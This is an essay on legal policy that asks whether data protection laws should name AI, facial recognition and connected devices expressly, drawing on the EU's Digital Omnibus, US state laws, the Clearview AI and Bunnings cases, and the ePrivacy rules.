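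## The view that the law should name AI expressly

India's government dropped AI from its data protection bill, but lawmakers elsewhere have started adding it to theirs. The European Commission and most EU governments want the GDPR to mention AI so that developers can be sure they may use personal data. Legislators in California and Connecticut have instead mentioned it so that people can find out about such uses and sometimes stop them.

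### The case for an express permission

A developer that trains a model on web text has no contract with the people in it and can't ask millions of strangers for consent, so legitimate interests is usually the only practical legal basis. In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that developers may rely on it if they meet the usual conditions. Supporters of an express clause think a company needs more certainty before it spends heavily on a model, because the board can revise its opinion and a court can disagree with it. The Rome court that annulled OpenAI's fine did not rule on the legal basis. An amendment to the GDPR would bind every authority and national court in the EU, so none of them could hold that AI training never qualifies.

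Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises a draft that moved much of the reform from the binding articles into recitals and European Data Protection Board guidance. The draft expanded the board's mandate, so the body that oversees enforcement would also have written more of the rules.

Ohm's argument about surveillance laws applies here too, because whether companies may train AI on the public's data is a large political choice. This is a good reason for a legislature to decide the question, though it doesn't show that the legislature should allow the training.

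### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as the data part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. (The part on the AI Act is a separate regulation, in force since July 2026.) The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. By then, the provisions that matter most to AI developers had changed a good deal.

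| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Article 88c: developing or operating AI may rest on legitimate interests, unless the person's rights override them or another law requires consent | Article 88bis: developing or operating AI may rest on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21 |
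| Sensitive data left in training sets | New exception, Article 9(2)(k) | Exception kept, with added safeguards |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower: depends on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person | Unchanged |
| Pseudonymised data | Article 41a: the Commission may set criteria | Article 25a: not personal data for a third party that can't identify the person |

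In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the first of these changes in a joint opinion on the proposal. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they considered Article 88c "unnecessary" because the EDPB had already confirmed that legitimate interests can support AI training. If legislators kept the clause, the authorities wanted it to be clearer about how a company must assess its interest, handle objections and inform people. Their disagreement with the Commission was therefore mainly about whether the GDPR needed to repeat what the law already allowed.

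National governments sided with the authorities at first. Their first draft also appeared to remove the new definition of personal data and a rewriting of Article 22 on automated decisions, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A second draft in April explicitly rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the rejection as final, but Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*, found new wording on the subject in a draft of 21 May. The wording was apparently outside the articles, because Denmark was still objecting to the removal of Article 88c in June. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), the Danish government wrote that it was difficult to see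 "any real simplification" for AI.

At the end of June the Council took the proposal off its agenda. Germany and seven other countries had asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech industry association. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft contained the clause again, now numbered 88bis. On 7 October the governments' ambassadors failed to agree, but they reached agreement two weeks later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). For developers, the promised certainty disappeared and returned within a few months.

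### Whether the balancing test survives

The privacy group noyb argues that the Council's text makes any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group points out that the clause covers people who have never been customers of an AI company, and material they posted decades ago.

The charge is wrong if taken literally. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, an article on a German AI website, explains that Article 88bis allows processing on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test stays because the new article refers to the usual conditions for that basis without replacing them. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. A company that trained a model on private messages about people's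 divorces would still have to justify doing so, and might fail.

In *KI* (2026), a September article on the leaked draft, noyb also predicted that the balance would almost always favour AI. This claim is harder to dismiss than the group's other one, because courts tend to assume that a new provision adds something to the law. If developers could already rely on legitimate interests, a judge might infer that legislators wrote Article 88bis to give AI extra weight in the balance. The authorities' view that the clause is unnecessary makes this inference slightly more tempting.

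There is some evidence that naming AI in the law would not give it special weight. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Council's description of its changes as "clarifications on the lawful ground" for processing. The preamble to the Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also presents the amendments as clarifications, but it adds that they should stimulate innovation, which a company's lawyer would cite to argue that AI does get special weight. A sentence in the regulation stating that it does not would settle the matter.

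noyb is mostly right about safeguards. The Council's text refers to Article 21, the right to object, and Article 24, the duty to take suitable measures to comply with the GDPR, but both already apply to AI. The text also gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission proposal it amended, which made that right unconditional. Under Article 21, a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds to continue. Cornelißen reads the Council's text as extending the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. That would be a small gain, since Article 21 now applies mainly to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task.

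Article 88bis also covers the development and operation of AI. Sartor and Lagioia wanted the law to be lenient about training a model and strict about applying it to a particular person, but the Council would put both under one permission. When the supermarket's model forecasts that Nora will run short of money, the chain is operating an AI system, so it could cite the new article just as the developer that trained the model could. The chain would still have to pass the balancing test, but the clause gives it no reason to be more careful with Nora than with an anonymous pattern in a training set.

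### Sensitive data left in the training set

To process special category data, a developer needs an exception from the GDPR's prohibition as well as a legal basis. Under the EU court's rulings on inferences, nearly every large collection of web text contains some of this data. The GDPR has an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, but it doesn't cover a post about a neighbour's illness. On a strict reading, a few such posts could make the training unlawful even if the developer easily passed the balancing test.

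The proposed exception would remove much of that risk, which probably makes it more valuable to developers than Article 88bis. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes it as a rule for sensitive data that a developer never wanted but can't fully avoid. A separate proposal, Article 4a of the AI Act, dealt with the deliberate use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. According to Cornelißen, the Council's version of the exception allows sensitive data to be present only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

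For a trained model, this would be a more practical rule than the existing right to erasure, which has no provision for data that nobody can isolate, but it raises new questions. A developer that deliberately copies a diabetes support forum can hardly call the health data incidental, but this is less clear if the forum is one of a billion pages that its program collected. The duty to delete starts when the company finds the data, so a company that avoids looking may have less to do, unless authorities insist on proper filtering beforehand. Filtering is also legally difficult, because software that searches text for signs of illness is itself processing health data.

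Drafts have also differed on how to treat what users type into a chatbot. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that the May draft excluded data collected through prompts from the exception. That limit makes sense because a user who tells a chatbot about their depression is dealing with the company directly, so the company can ask for consent, which it can't do with a stranger whose name turns up on a forum. The same draft gave rebuilding the model as an example of disproportionate effort, so a developer would not have to retrain a large model to remove a few sentences.

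### Pseudonymised data

To pseudonymise data, an organisation replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes and keeps the key separately. The Commission proposed to deal with such data by changing the definition of personal data. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, so the GDPR wouldn't apply to that organisation's use of it. The Commission presented this as a summary of recent case law. The authorities replied that the proposal went further than the court had, and White quotes the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

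The Council kept the definition unchanged but moved part of the idea into Article 25a. Suppose the bicycle shop replaces each customer's name with a code, keeps the key, and sells five years of purchase records to an AI developer. If the developer can't work out who the customers are, the records aren't personal data in its hands, though they still are in the shop's. If the developer passes them to a loyalty-card company that can match the purchases to its own members, they become personal data again. A processor, such as the shop's cloud company, stays under the GDPR regardless.

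Reports differ on how much the Council's position changes the definition of personal data. Most describe the definition as unchanged, while Rijo calls the result a "relative" definition, meaning that the same file can be personal data for one company and not for another. Both are accurate, because the definition's wording stays the same but a later article limits its effect.

For developers that buy data, Article 25a offers more certainty than Article 88bis, because a company outside the GDPR needs no legal basis. But that certainty may not last. A developer that can't link records of rare bicycle parts to anyone this year might be able to link them to a named member of a cycling forum next year. The reform is meant to reduce dependence on the EDPB's guidance, but it would create a need for more, because the Council wants the board to explain how organisations should pseudonymise and anonymise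 data in practice.

### The vote and what remains to be decided

Accounts of Germany's position conflict. In October noyb reported that the Council had approved the AI clause "with the support of Germany", but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Most likely, Germany supported the clause but voted against the package. German drafting suggestions that noyb published in September went further than the Irish text and would have limited people's rights to information and correction against AI companies. Germany reportedly objected to the final text on other grounds. It wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, an advance assessment of the effects, and a shorter wait before websites may ask again about cookies. A German vote against the package therefore does not indicate doubt about AI training.

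The Council's position isn't law. Parliament has to adopt its own position before the two can negotiate, and Rudl expects that in February 2027. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments, including 248 centre-right EPP amendments that noyb rates as weakening privacy. Any of the clauses could still change or be removed.

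Parliament will also have to decide how far to limit people's requests for their own data. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, and the Council has kept a milder rule on unfounded or excessive requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, as Turki notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026). The second camp would be the most worried by a law that permits more AI processing while making it harder to inspect.

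### The case for disclosure and limits

People who want the law to expose or restrict AI argue that most data protection rights are useless to a person who doesn't know what a company is doing. A notice about "improving our services" doesn't tell customers that the company is training a model on their messages. These reformers also want to stop a company from arguing that it no longer holds any data about a customer because it can't find that customer's row in its model. A legislature can rule out this argument with one clause instead of leaving it open until a court interprets the general wording.

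California named AI expressly in Assembly Bill 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2025. It amended the CCPA to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. A business in California therefore can't defend itself by arguing that a model contains only numbers, though a business in Europe still might.

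The amendment does less for web text than it seems to, because since 2023 the CCPA has excluded information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the consumer or widely distributed media. That exclusion covers much of what developers collect online. The right to deletion still applies only to information that a business collected from the consumer. The amendment is most useful where a company trains a model on its own customers' emails, purchases or support calls. Even there, it doesn't specify whether the company must retrain the model after a deletion request or may just block the output. The "capable of outputting" test is also awkward, because a chatbot can invent a plausible home address for someone who never appeared in its training data.

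California's privacy agency named AI in its draft rules on automated decisions, but removed the term in 2025 after businesses and politicians, including Newsom, criticised the rules as too broad. The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses must comply with the main duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. Businesses must explain the technology before using it, answer questions about how it reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out.

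These rules will probably affect more people than AB 1008, although they don't name AI. They apply equally to a neural network and an old scoring formula, which is fair because a rejected applicant doesn't care which one the lender used. Their weak point is that the rules on automated decisions don't apply if someone who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Employers will disagree with the agency about how much reading counts as a review.

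Connecticut chose the narrowest kind of disclosure. Senate Bill 1295, enacted in June 2025 and effective from 1 July 2026, requires a company's privacy notice to state whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT. This requirement is cheap to comply with and easy to check, and it lets journalists and regulators compare companies. But it gives people no specific right to refuse the training, and it doesn't require a company to disclose that it is training an image generator or a facial recognition system. Since few people read privacy notices, the requirement may mainly affect companies that would be embarrassed to disclose the practice.

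The same Connecticut act made a less noticeable change that may matter more. Residents could previously opt out of profiling for important decisions only if the decisions were "solely" automated. The legislature removed "solely", so a company can no longer avoid the opt-out by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation.

Vietnam's *Personal Data Protection Law*, passed in June 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, names technologies more freely, with an article on big data, AI, blockchain, virtual worlds and cloud computing. Organisations must use personal data in these settings only for proper purposes and to the extent necessary, build in suitable security, and classify AI processing by risk. The first two duties largely repeat the general law. Risk classification goes beyond it, but companies need further rules to know which uses belong in which class. The reference to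 virtual worlds, which technology companies promoted heavily around 2021, already looks dated.

### Deciding what counts as AI

Any law that names AI has to define it. The Commission's Article 88c borrowed the AI Act's definition of an "AI system", which depends on whether a machine infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The clause also covered an "AI model", a term the AI Act doesn't define, although it does define a "general-purpose AI model". Some companies that wanted the permission complained about this gap and asked legislators to regulate the activity instead of relying on the label.

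The bicycle shop probably isn't using AI if it predicts repairs by averaging the age at which past customers' chains wore out, but it probably is if it trains a small neural network on the same records. The predictions might be nearly identical, yet only the network would come under Article 88bis. The shop could still rely on ordinary legitimate interests for its averages, so the difference would matter only if courts gave AI extra weight, in which case the law would reward the shop for choosing the more complicated method.

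Companies will also try to fit or avoid the definition of AI, depending on which benefits them. They have a reason to describe their software as ordinary statistics if the law restricts AI, and to add an AI feature to a project that had none if the law gives AI a permission. Schrems warns of the second problem, saying that companies could use their data for any project with "some 'AI' component". Authorities applying the Digital Omnibus would have to judge whether the AI was the purpose of the processing or an excuse for it, which is no easier than judging whether an interest is legitimate.

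South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act*, as amended in 2023, mentions AI without depending on a definition of it. It lets people refuse or seek an explanation of certain decisions by fully automated systems, "including" systems that use AI. Because the rule covers fully automated systems generally, a company gains nothing by arguing that its software isn't AI, and a court can't conclude that the legislature overlooked AI. This approach works well for a right or a duty, but a permission drafted the same way would cover all automated processing, far more than the Commission asked for.

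## Does general wording cover facial recognition?

Facial recognition is a good test of the four views because authorities and courts have been ruling on it for years. If they have successfully applied general terms such as "personal data" and "biometric data" to it, legislators did little harm by leaving it out of most statutes, and people who want the law to name technologies need a better example. If companies have escaped the law because those terms didn't cover facial recognition, the case for naming technologies is strong.

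### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face yields biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows identification. The prohibition on using special category data applies to that data only if the purpose is to identify someone. A shop that computes a single facial template to look for a shoplifter therefore holds biometric data, while a photographer who stores a large collection of portraits may not.

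Austria's data protection authority applied this test to Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of a huge database of faces. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) reports that the authority treated three steps together as special category processing: scanning the complainant's face, extracting its distinctive features and translating them into vectors (biometric templates). The authority added that Clearview would have broken the law even if the data had counted as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, because the complainant's privacy clearly outweighed the company's commercial interests.

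Software that only estimates a customer's age usually falls outside the prohibition. In guidelines on video devices adopted in January 2020, the EDPB gave the example of a shop that chooses advertisements to suit each customer's apparent age and gender. The prohibition doesn't apply if the system only sorts people into groups, but it does if the shop stores templates so that another screen can recognise the same customer a few minutes later, even if nobody learns the customer's name. Either way, the shop is using personal data and needs a legal basis and a notice.

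The general wording covers mood detection poorly. An employer's software can infer boredom or anger from a worker's face without identifying anyone, and although a prediction of depression might count as health data, a prediction of boredom would not. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by specifically banning systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The act also defines biometric data without the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm unique identification.

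A shop with a watch list scans everyone who comes in, though almost nobody matches. It could argue that it is trying to identify only the people on the list. South Wales Police made a similar argument about their street cameras in the *Bridges* case, pointing out that they immediately deleted the templates of people who didn't match. The High Court rejected the argument in 2019. The software must compute a template distinctive enough to tell a passer-by from other people before it can rule that person out, so the police were processing the biometric data of everyone they scanned. The court was applying Britain's separate rules for police, but the relevant words are nearly the same as the GDPR's.

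### How Clearview AI works

*The New York Times* exposed Clearview's business in January 2020. The fullest public account of its methods comes from British court proceedings and appears in the Upper Tribunal's decision in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Programs called scrapers visit public web pages and copy the pictures they find, along with the page's address, any caption and, on social media, the profile's name and description. They don't access password-protected pages. Clearview's own general scraper skips sites that instruct search engines not to visit, but Clearview also uses pictures from outside contractors, whose scrapers ignore such instructions.

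Clearview then discards the pictures without faces and uses a machine-learning algorithm to compute a vector for each face in the rest. It stores similar vectors close together, which speeds up searching. A customer, typically a police force, uploads a picture of an unknown person. Clearview's system looks for vectors similar to that person's and returns the matching pictures with links to their sources. The US appeals judge David Hamilton (2026) observes in *In re Clearview AI* that those links can reveal a person's name, relationships, politics and religion. According to noyb, the company says it has collected more than 60 billion photos.

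Unlike the customers in the bicycle shop's file, the people in Clearview's photos never dealt with the company. Authorities still had little trouble applying the old definitions. In February 2021, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones found that Clearview had unlawfully collected images of Canadians' faces without consent. The federal commissioner was applying PIPEDA, whose general definition of personal information doesn't mention faces.

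Six European authorities then ruled against the company.

| Country | Date of decision | Amount | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data of people in Italy |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Enforcement notice, under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete the biometric data |
| France | October 2022 and April 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop unlawful collection and delete data |
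| Austria | May 2023 | No fine | Erase the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for non-compliance | End the continuing violations |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, or just over €100 million if Clearview also incurs the full Dutch penalty. France imposed its additional fine after the company failed to send any proof of compliance within two months, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* explains that Clearview can't appeal against the Dutch fine because it didn't object to the decision.

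Among these countries, the company has fought only in the United Kingdom.

### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Clearview had no office in the UK when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, fined it. Its few British customers had run 721 searches during trials of the service between June 2019 and March 2020. The GDPR and its British version nevertheless apply to a foreign company if its data processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU or the UK, respectively. Both exclude activities outside the scope of EU law, including national security.

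In October 2023 a lower tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring. But it ruled that the ICO had no power to act, because the company served foreign police and security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion protects only matters that member states kept for themselves, and does not extend to a private company whose customers are foreign governments. It also read "monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can profile people later may be enough, even if nobody is watching. A company can also come under the law because its processing relates to monitoring that its customers carry out. The tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which must now decide whether Clearview broke the rules and whether the fine was right.

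Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company denies monitoring anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO, argued in writing that the court must dismiss the appeal if it finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whatever its customers do.

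More than four years after the fine, British judges are still arguing about the general terms "monitoring", "related to" and "the scope of Union law", none of which concerns facial recognition. Even if the GDPR had explicitly mentioned facial recognition, Clearview would have had the same defence unless the drafters had also written a special rule for foreign companies.

### A fine that nobody can collect

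Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. Greece could not deliver its decision because, its New York consulate reported, no company representative came to receive it. The United States and EU countries have no treaty for enforcing such fines, and Clearview appears to have no European assets to seize. One Greek official told Solomon that the Greek authority never expected the money and had chosen a €20 million fine to "name and shame" the company.

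The orders to delete data haven't worked either. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that the data of people in Italy were still on Clearview's servers in 2025. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that the company couldn't delete the data of French residents because a photo doesn't show whether someone is a French citizen. In a separate case, however, Clearview told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted certain data. Clearview can evidently delete some data about a person who asks, even if it can't sort its database by country.

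Authorities have had more success against Clearview's European customers than against Clearview itself, which has no European address. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they too risk fines. Clearview says it now has no customers in the EU. This protects Europeans from searches by their own police, but American police can still use Clearview to search for them.

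The remaining option is to pursue the company's managers. The Dutch authority has been investigating whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes, and pointed out that executives could face prison if they travel to Europe. Such a prosecution would depend on Austria's criminal provision and would not need a new definition of facial recognition.

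### Bunnings, the regulator and the tribunal

Clearview is a fairly easy case, because it copied billions of strangers' faces to sell searches of them. A shop that wants to keep violent people away from its staff has a more sympathetic purpose. Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. The system compared everyone who entered with a list of people the chain considered high-risk. Bunnings said that if someone didn't match, it deleted their data in 0.00417 seconds.

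Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 treats biometric information as sensitive if an organisation will use it for automated identification, but has no special rule for faces. An organisation needs consent to collect sensitive information unless an exception applies, such as when it reasonably believes the collection is necessary to deal with suspected serious wrongdoing.

Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists five points on which Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings in November 2024. Customers hadn't consented to the scanning and didn't know about it because signs were unclear or missing. Bunnings lacked relevant staff training and a clear policy on the data. The scanning also went beyond the minimum reasonably needed to deal with organised theft and threatening behaviour. The Commissioner accepted that the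 technology could reduce violence and theft but considered it disproportionate to scan thousands of people for that purpose.

Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the case. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* reports that on 4 February 2026 the tribunal decided the chain hadn't needed consent, because it could show that customers had repeatedly attacked or threatened people in its stores and stolen on a serious scale. Bright Law's *Case note* explains that the tribunal considered facial recognition a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders, so the exception to the consent requirement applied. But the tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings hadn't been open about its practices or told customers properly. According to the regulator, the OAIC, the tribunal also expected a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the risks beforehand.

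The Commissioner and the tribunal agreed that the act covered the system, even though a scan lasted only a few milliseconds, so Bunnings needed an exception. According to LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, they also agreed on how to test whether the exception applied, but disagreed about the facts. To settle that disagreement, Parliament would have had to decide how much crime justifies scanning every customer, not just add a clause mentioning facial recognition.

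Spain's data protection authority had already applied the GDPR more strictly. In 2021 it fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers to find people courts had banned from its stores. The GDPR has no exception like Australia's, which a shop can apply on its own judgement, so a Spanish shop would generally need a specific law allowing the scanning. The general wording of both laws therefore covers the bicycle shop's watch list, but the list might be lawful in Sydney and unlawful in Madrid.

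The delay in finding out how general wording applies is a better argument against it than any failure of coverage. Bunnings had stopped using its system more than four years before it learned whether it had needed consent. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* uses the ruling to advise other retailers, but still describes a standard that is hard to meet. A shop with less evidence of violence than Bunnings had can't be sure it would meet it.

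### Illinois names the face and lets people sue

In 2008, Illinois passed a law solely about biometrics, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). It lists scans of "hand or face geometry" alongside fingerprints, voiceprints and eye scans. A company must tell people in writing why it is collecting this data and how long it will keep it, and must get a written release from them. These requirements are far clearer than the exception that the Commissioner and the tribunal disagreed about in Australia.

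BIPA also lets individuals sue without proving a financial loss. A court can award up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees. Facebook settled a case over its photo-tagging software for $650 million. Hamilton also lists settlements of $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap. In November 2021, months after a judge approved its settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's templates. The company cited wider concerns about the technology, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason.

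BIPA also changed Clearview's business more than any European decision has. In 2022, to settle a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the company accepted a permanent injunction that bars it from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. Its customers had included private companies trying to identify people in surveillance footage, but since the settlement, if not earlier, it has sold only to government agencies and their contractors. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out. After some other states passed privacy laws covering biometric data, Clearview either offered residents there the same option or stopped doing business in those states.

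A second Clearview settlement gives a rough measure of how much more claims are worth under a law that names biometrics. The company couldn't afford a large payment, so it offered the people in its database the value of a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Hamilton described even the claims from those three states as "square-peg-round-hole", because none of their laws specifically targeted the use of biometric data. But the plaintiffs there relied mainly on laws about unfair competition, computer crime and the commercial use of a person's identity, so we can infer little from the settlement about how BIPA would compare with a comprehensive law like the GDPR. In July 2026 the appeals court overturned the approval of the settlement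 because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who were to get one share.

Naming the technology didn't prevent expensive disputes over what BIPA meant, and companies waited almost 18 years to learn roughly what a violation would cost them. In a 2023 case about employees of the White Castle restaurant chain who scanned their fingerprints at work, the Illinois Supreme Court decided that each scan of the same person is a new violation. White Castle put its possible damages at more than $17 billion. The legislature amended the act in August 2024 to allow each person a single recovery for repeated scans by the same method. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that this limit also applied to lawsuits already under way, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains.

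Judges also disagreed about whom the act protects. Clayton Zellmer never had a Facebook account, but friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software computed a "face signature", a string of numbers, for each face in a photo and compared it with stored templates of Facebook users. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone. It held that face signatures weren't covered, because Facebook had shown that they couldn't be used to identify people who weren't users.

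Zellmer's position was much like that of the passers-by in Cardiff, whose templates also matched nobody, but the High Court protected the passers-by under wording that does not mention face geometry. The outcomes differed partly because the British judges asked what the police were trying to do with the templates, while the American judges asked what anyone could do with the signatures. Although the Illinois law names scans of faces, a court still had to decide which scans it covered.

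Like the Illinois law, Texas's 2009 biometric law names face geometry, but only the attorney general can sue under it. Texas brought its first case under the law in 2022, against Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The 13 years without a lawsuit suggest that individuals' right to sue did more than the wording of the law to change what companies did in Illinois.

### The European ban and the Chinese rules

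Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security cameras. Authorities reached the same result under the GDPR in the Clearview cases, but only after each had worked through legal bases, exceptions and competing interests. The AI Act's ban doesn't require that analysis, so an engineer can understand it without a lawyer, and a company can't avoid it by claiming a good purpose.

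It is also narrow. It doesn't cover the bicycle shop's watch list, or a developer that scrapes faces to train an image generator, because neither is building a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping. It doesn't clearly require a company to delete a database it built earlier, either. It closely describes Clearview's business but may not apply to the company. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell systems in the EU or whose systems' output is used there, and Clearview says it has no EU customers. The GDPR's older and vaguer rule about monitoring behaviour gives authorities a better argument against the company.

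China's facial recognition measures, in force since June 2025, regulate ordinary uses in much more detail. *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (Hogenhout and Wangmo, 2025) summarises the main duties. An organisation may use the technology only where necessary for a clearly defined purpose, and must choose the least intrusive method. It can't make a face scan the only way to get a service if other means of identification are available. It should normally keep the data on the device that collected them, and must register with the provincial internet authority once it stores the faces of more than 100,000 people.

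These rules give a Shanghai property company that wants face scanners at the gates of its apartment blocks more specific guidance than the GDPR gives a British one. The company must offer residents another way in, such as a card, and it can count faces to see whether it has to register. But it still has to decide whether face scanning is "necessary", the kind of judgement the Commissioner and the tribunal disagreed about in the Bunnings case. There is little public evidence so far of how many Chinese companies have changed their systems.

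General wording has covered the identification of faces in almost every case that reached an authority or court. The main gap is mood detection. Laws that name facial recognition gave companies clearer instructions on consent, scraping and registration. But Clearview cut off its private customers because of a lawsuit in a US state where people could sue it and a court could enforce the result. European authorities could rely on neither private lawsuits nor a court able to enforce their decisions against the company.

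## Does general wording cover connected devices?

Authorities can enforce the law more easily against the makers of connected devices than against Clearview, because the makers have local subsidiaries and want to keep selling their products. Authorities have also had little trouble classifying the data, since readings linked to a customer's account are plainly personal data. Applying the duties is harder. A company often has to ask people before it collects their data, but many devices have no screen on which to ask. Everyone a device records has rights, but usually only the buyer deals with the maker. Several companies may also use the same readings, each for its own purposes.

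### What the EU's authorities wrote in 2014

The EU's data protection authorities, working through the Article 29 Working Party, which the EDPB later replaced, described all of these problems 19 months before the EU adopted the GDPR. Their *Opinion 8/2014 on Recent Developments on the Internet of Things* (Article 29 Working Party, 2014) examined wearable devices, gadgets for tracking one's own habits and health, and home automation. It concluded that data from these technologies are often personal, because even heating and lighting records can reveal how a particular family lives.

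The working party observed that makers usually did not design sensors to inform people or collect their consent. It added that consent is not valid if users don't know what a device is recording. It gave the same rights to anyone a device records, whether or not that person owns the device. A maker that decides what its product collects, how often, and who receives the data is a controller. An insurer that hands out step counters to set its premiums is also a controller, even though it had no say in what the counters measure.

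Some of the opinion's examples are as specific as any statute on devices could be. In one, a heart-rate monitor contains a second sensor, for blood oxygen, that the maker doesn't disclose on the device or in its app. The maker must leave that sensor off until it has told the user and obtained explicit consent. In another, a connected fire alarm also detects whether anyone is home, and the owner must be able to turn off that feature and still use the alarm.

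There seems to be no public record of a decision to leave devices out of the GDPR, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One possible explanation is that the working party's opinion did not ask legislators for a chapter on devices. The working party thought that existing law already covered devices, and it addressed its recommendations to manufacturers, app developers and standards bodies. It also admitted that nobody could predict how far the Internet of Things would develop.

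General provisions in the draft GDPR already addressed some of the complaints. For example, the working party expected the draft's right to data portability to help users who could not take their data to a competing service. Leaving out rules specific to devices was probably a reasonable choice in 2016, but it depended partly on a second law. The GDPR's preamble left the rules on electronic communications to a later review of the ePrivacy Directive, and the regulation proposed after that review was never adopted.

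### Consent on a device without a screen

The EU's strictest rule on device data is still Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law amended in 2009. It requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on the user's "terminal equipment" or reads information already there. It makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. Most people know the rule from cookie banners. The rule protects the device as part of the user's private sphere, so it covers all information on the device, personal or not.

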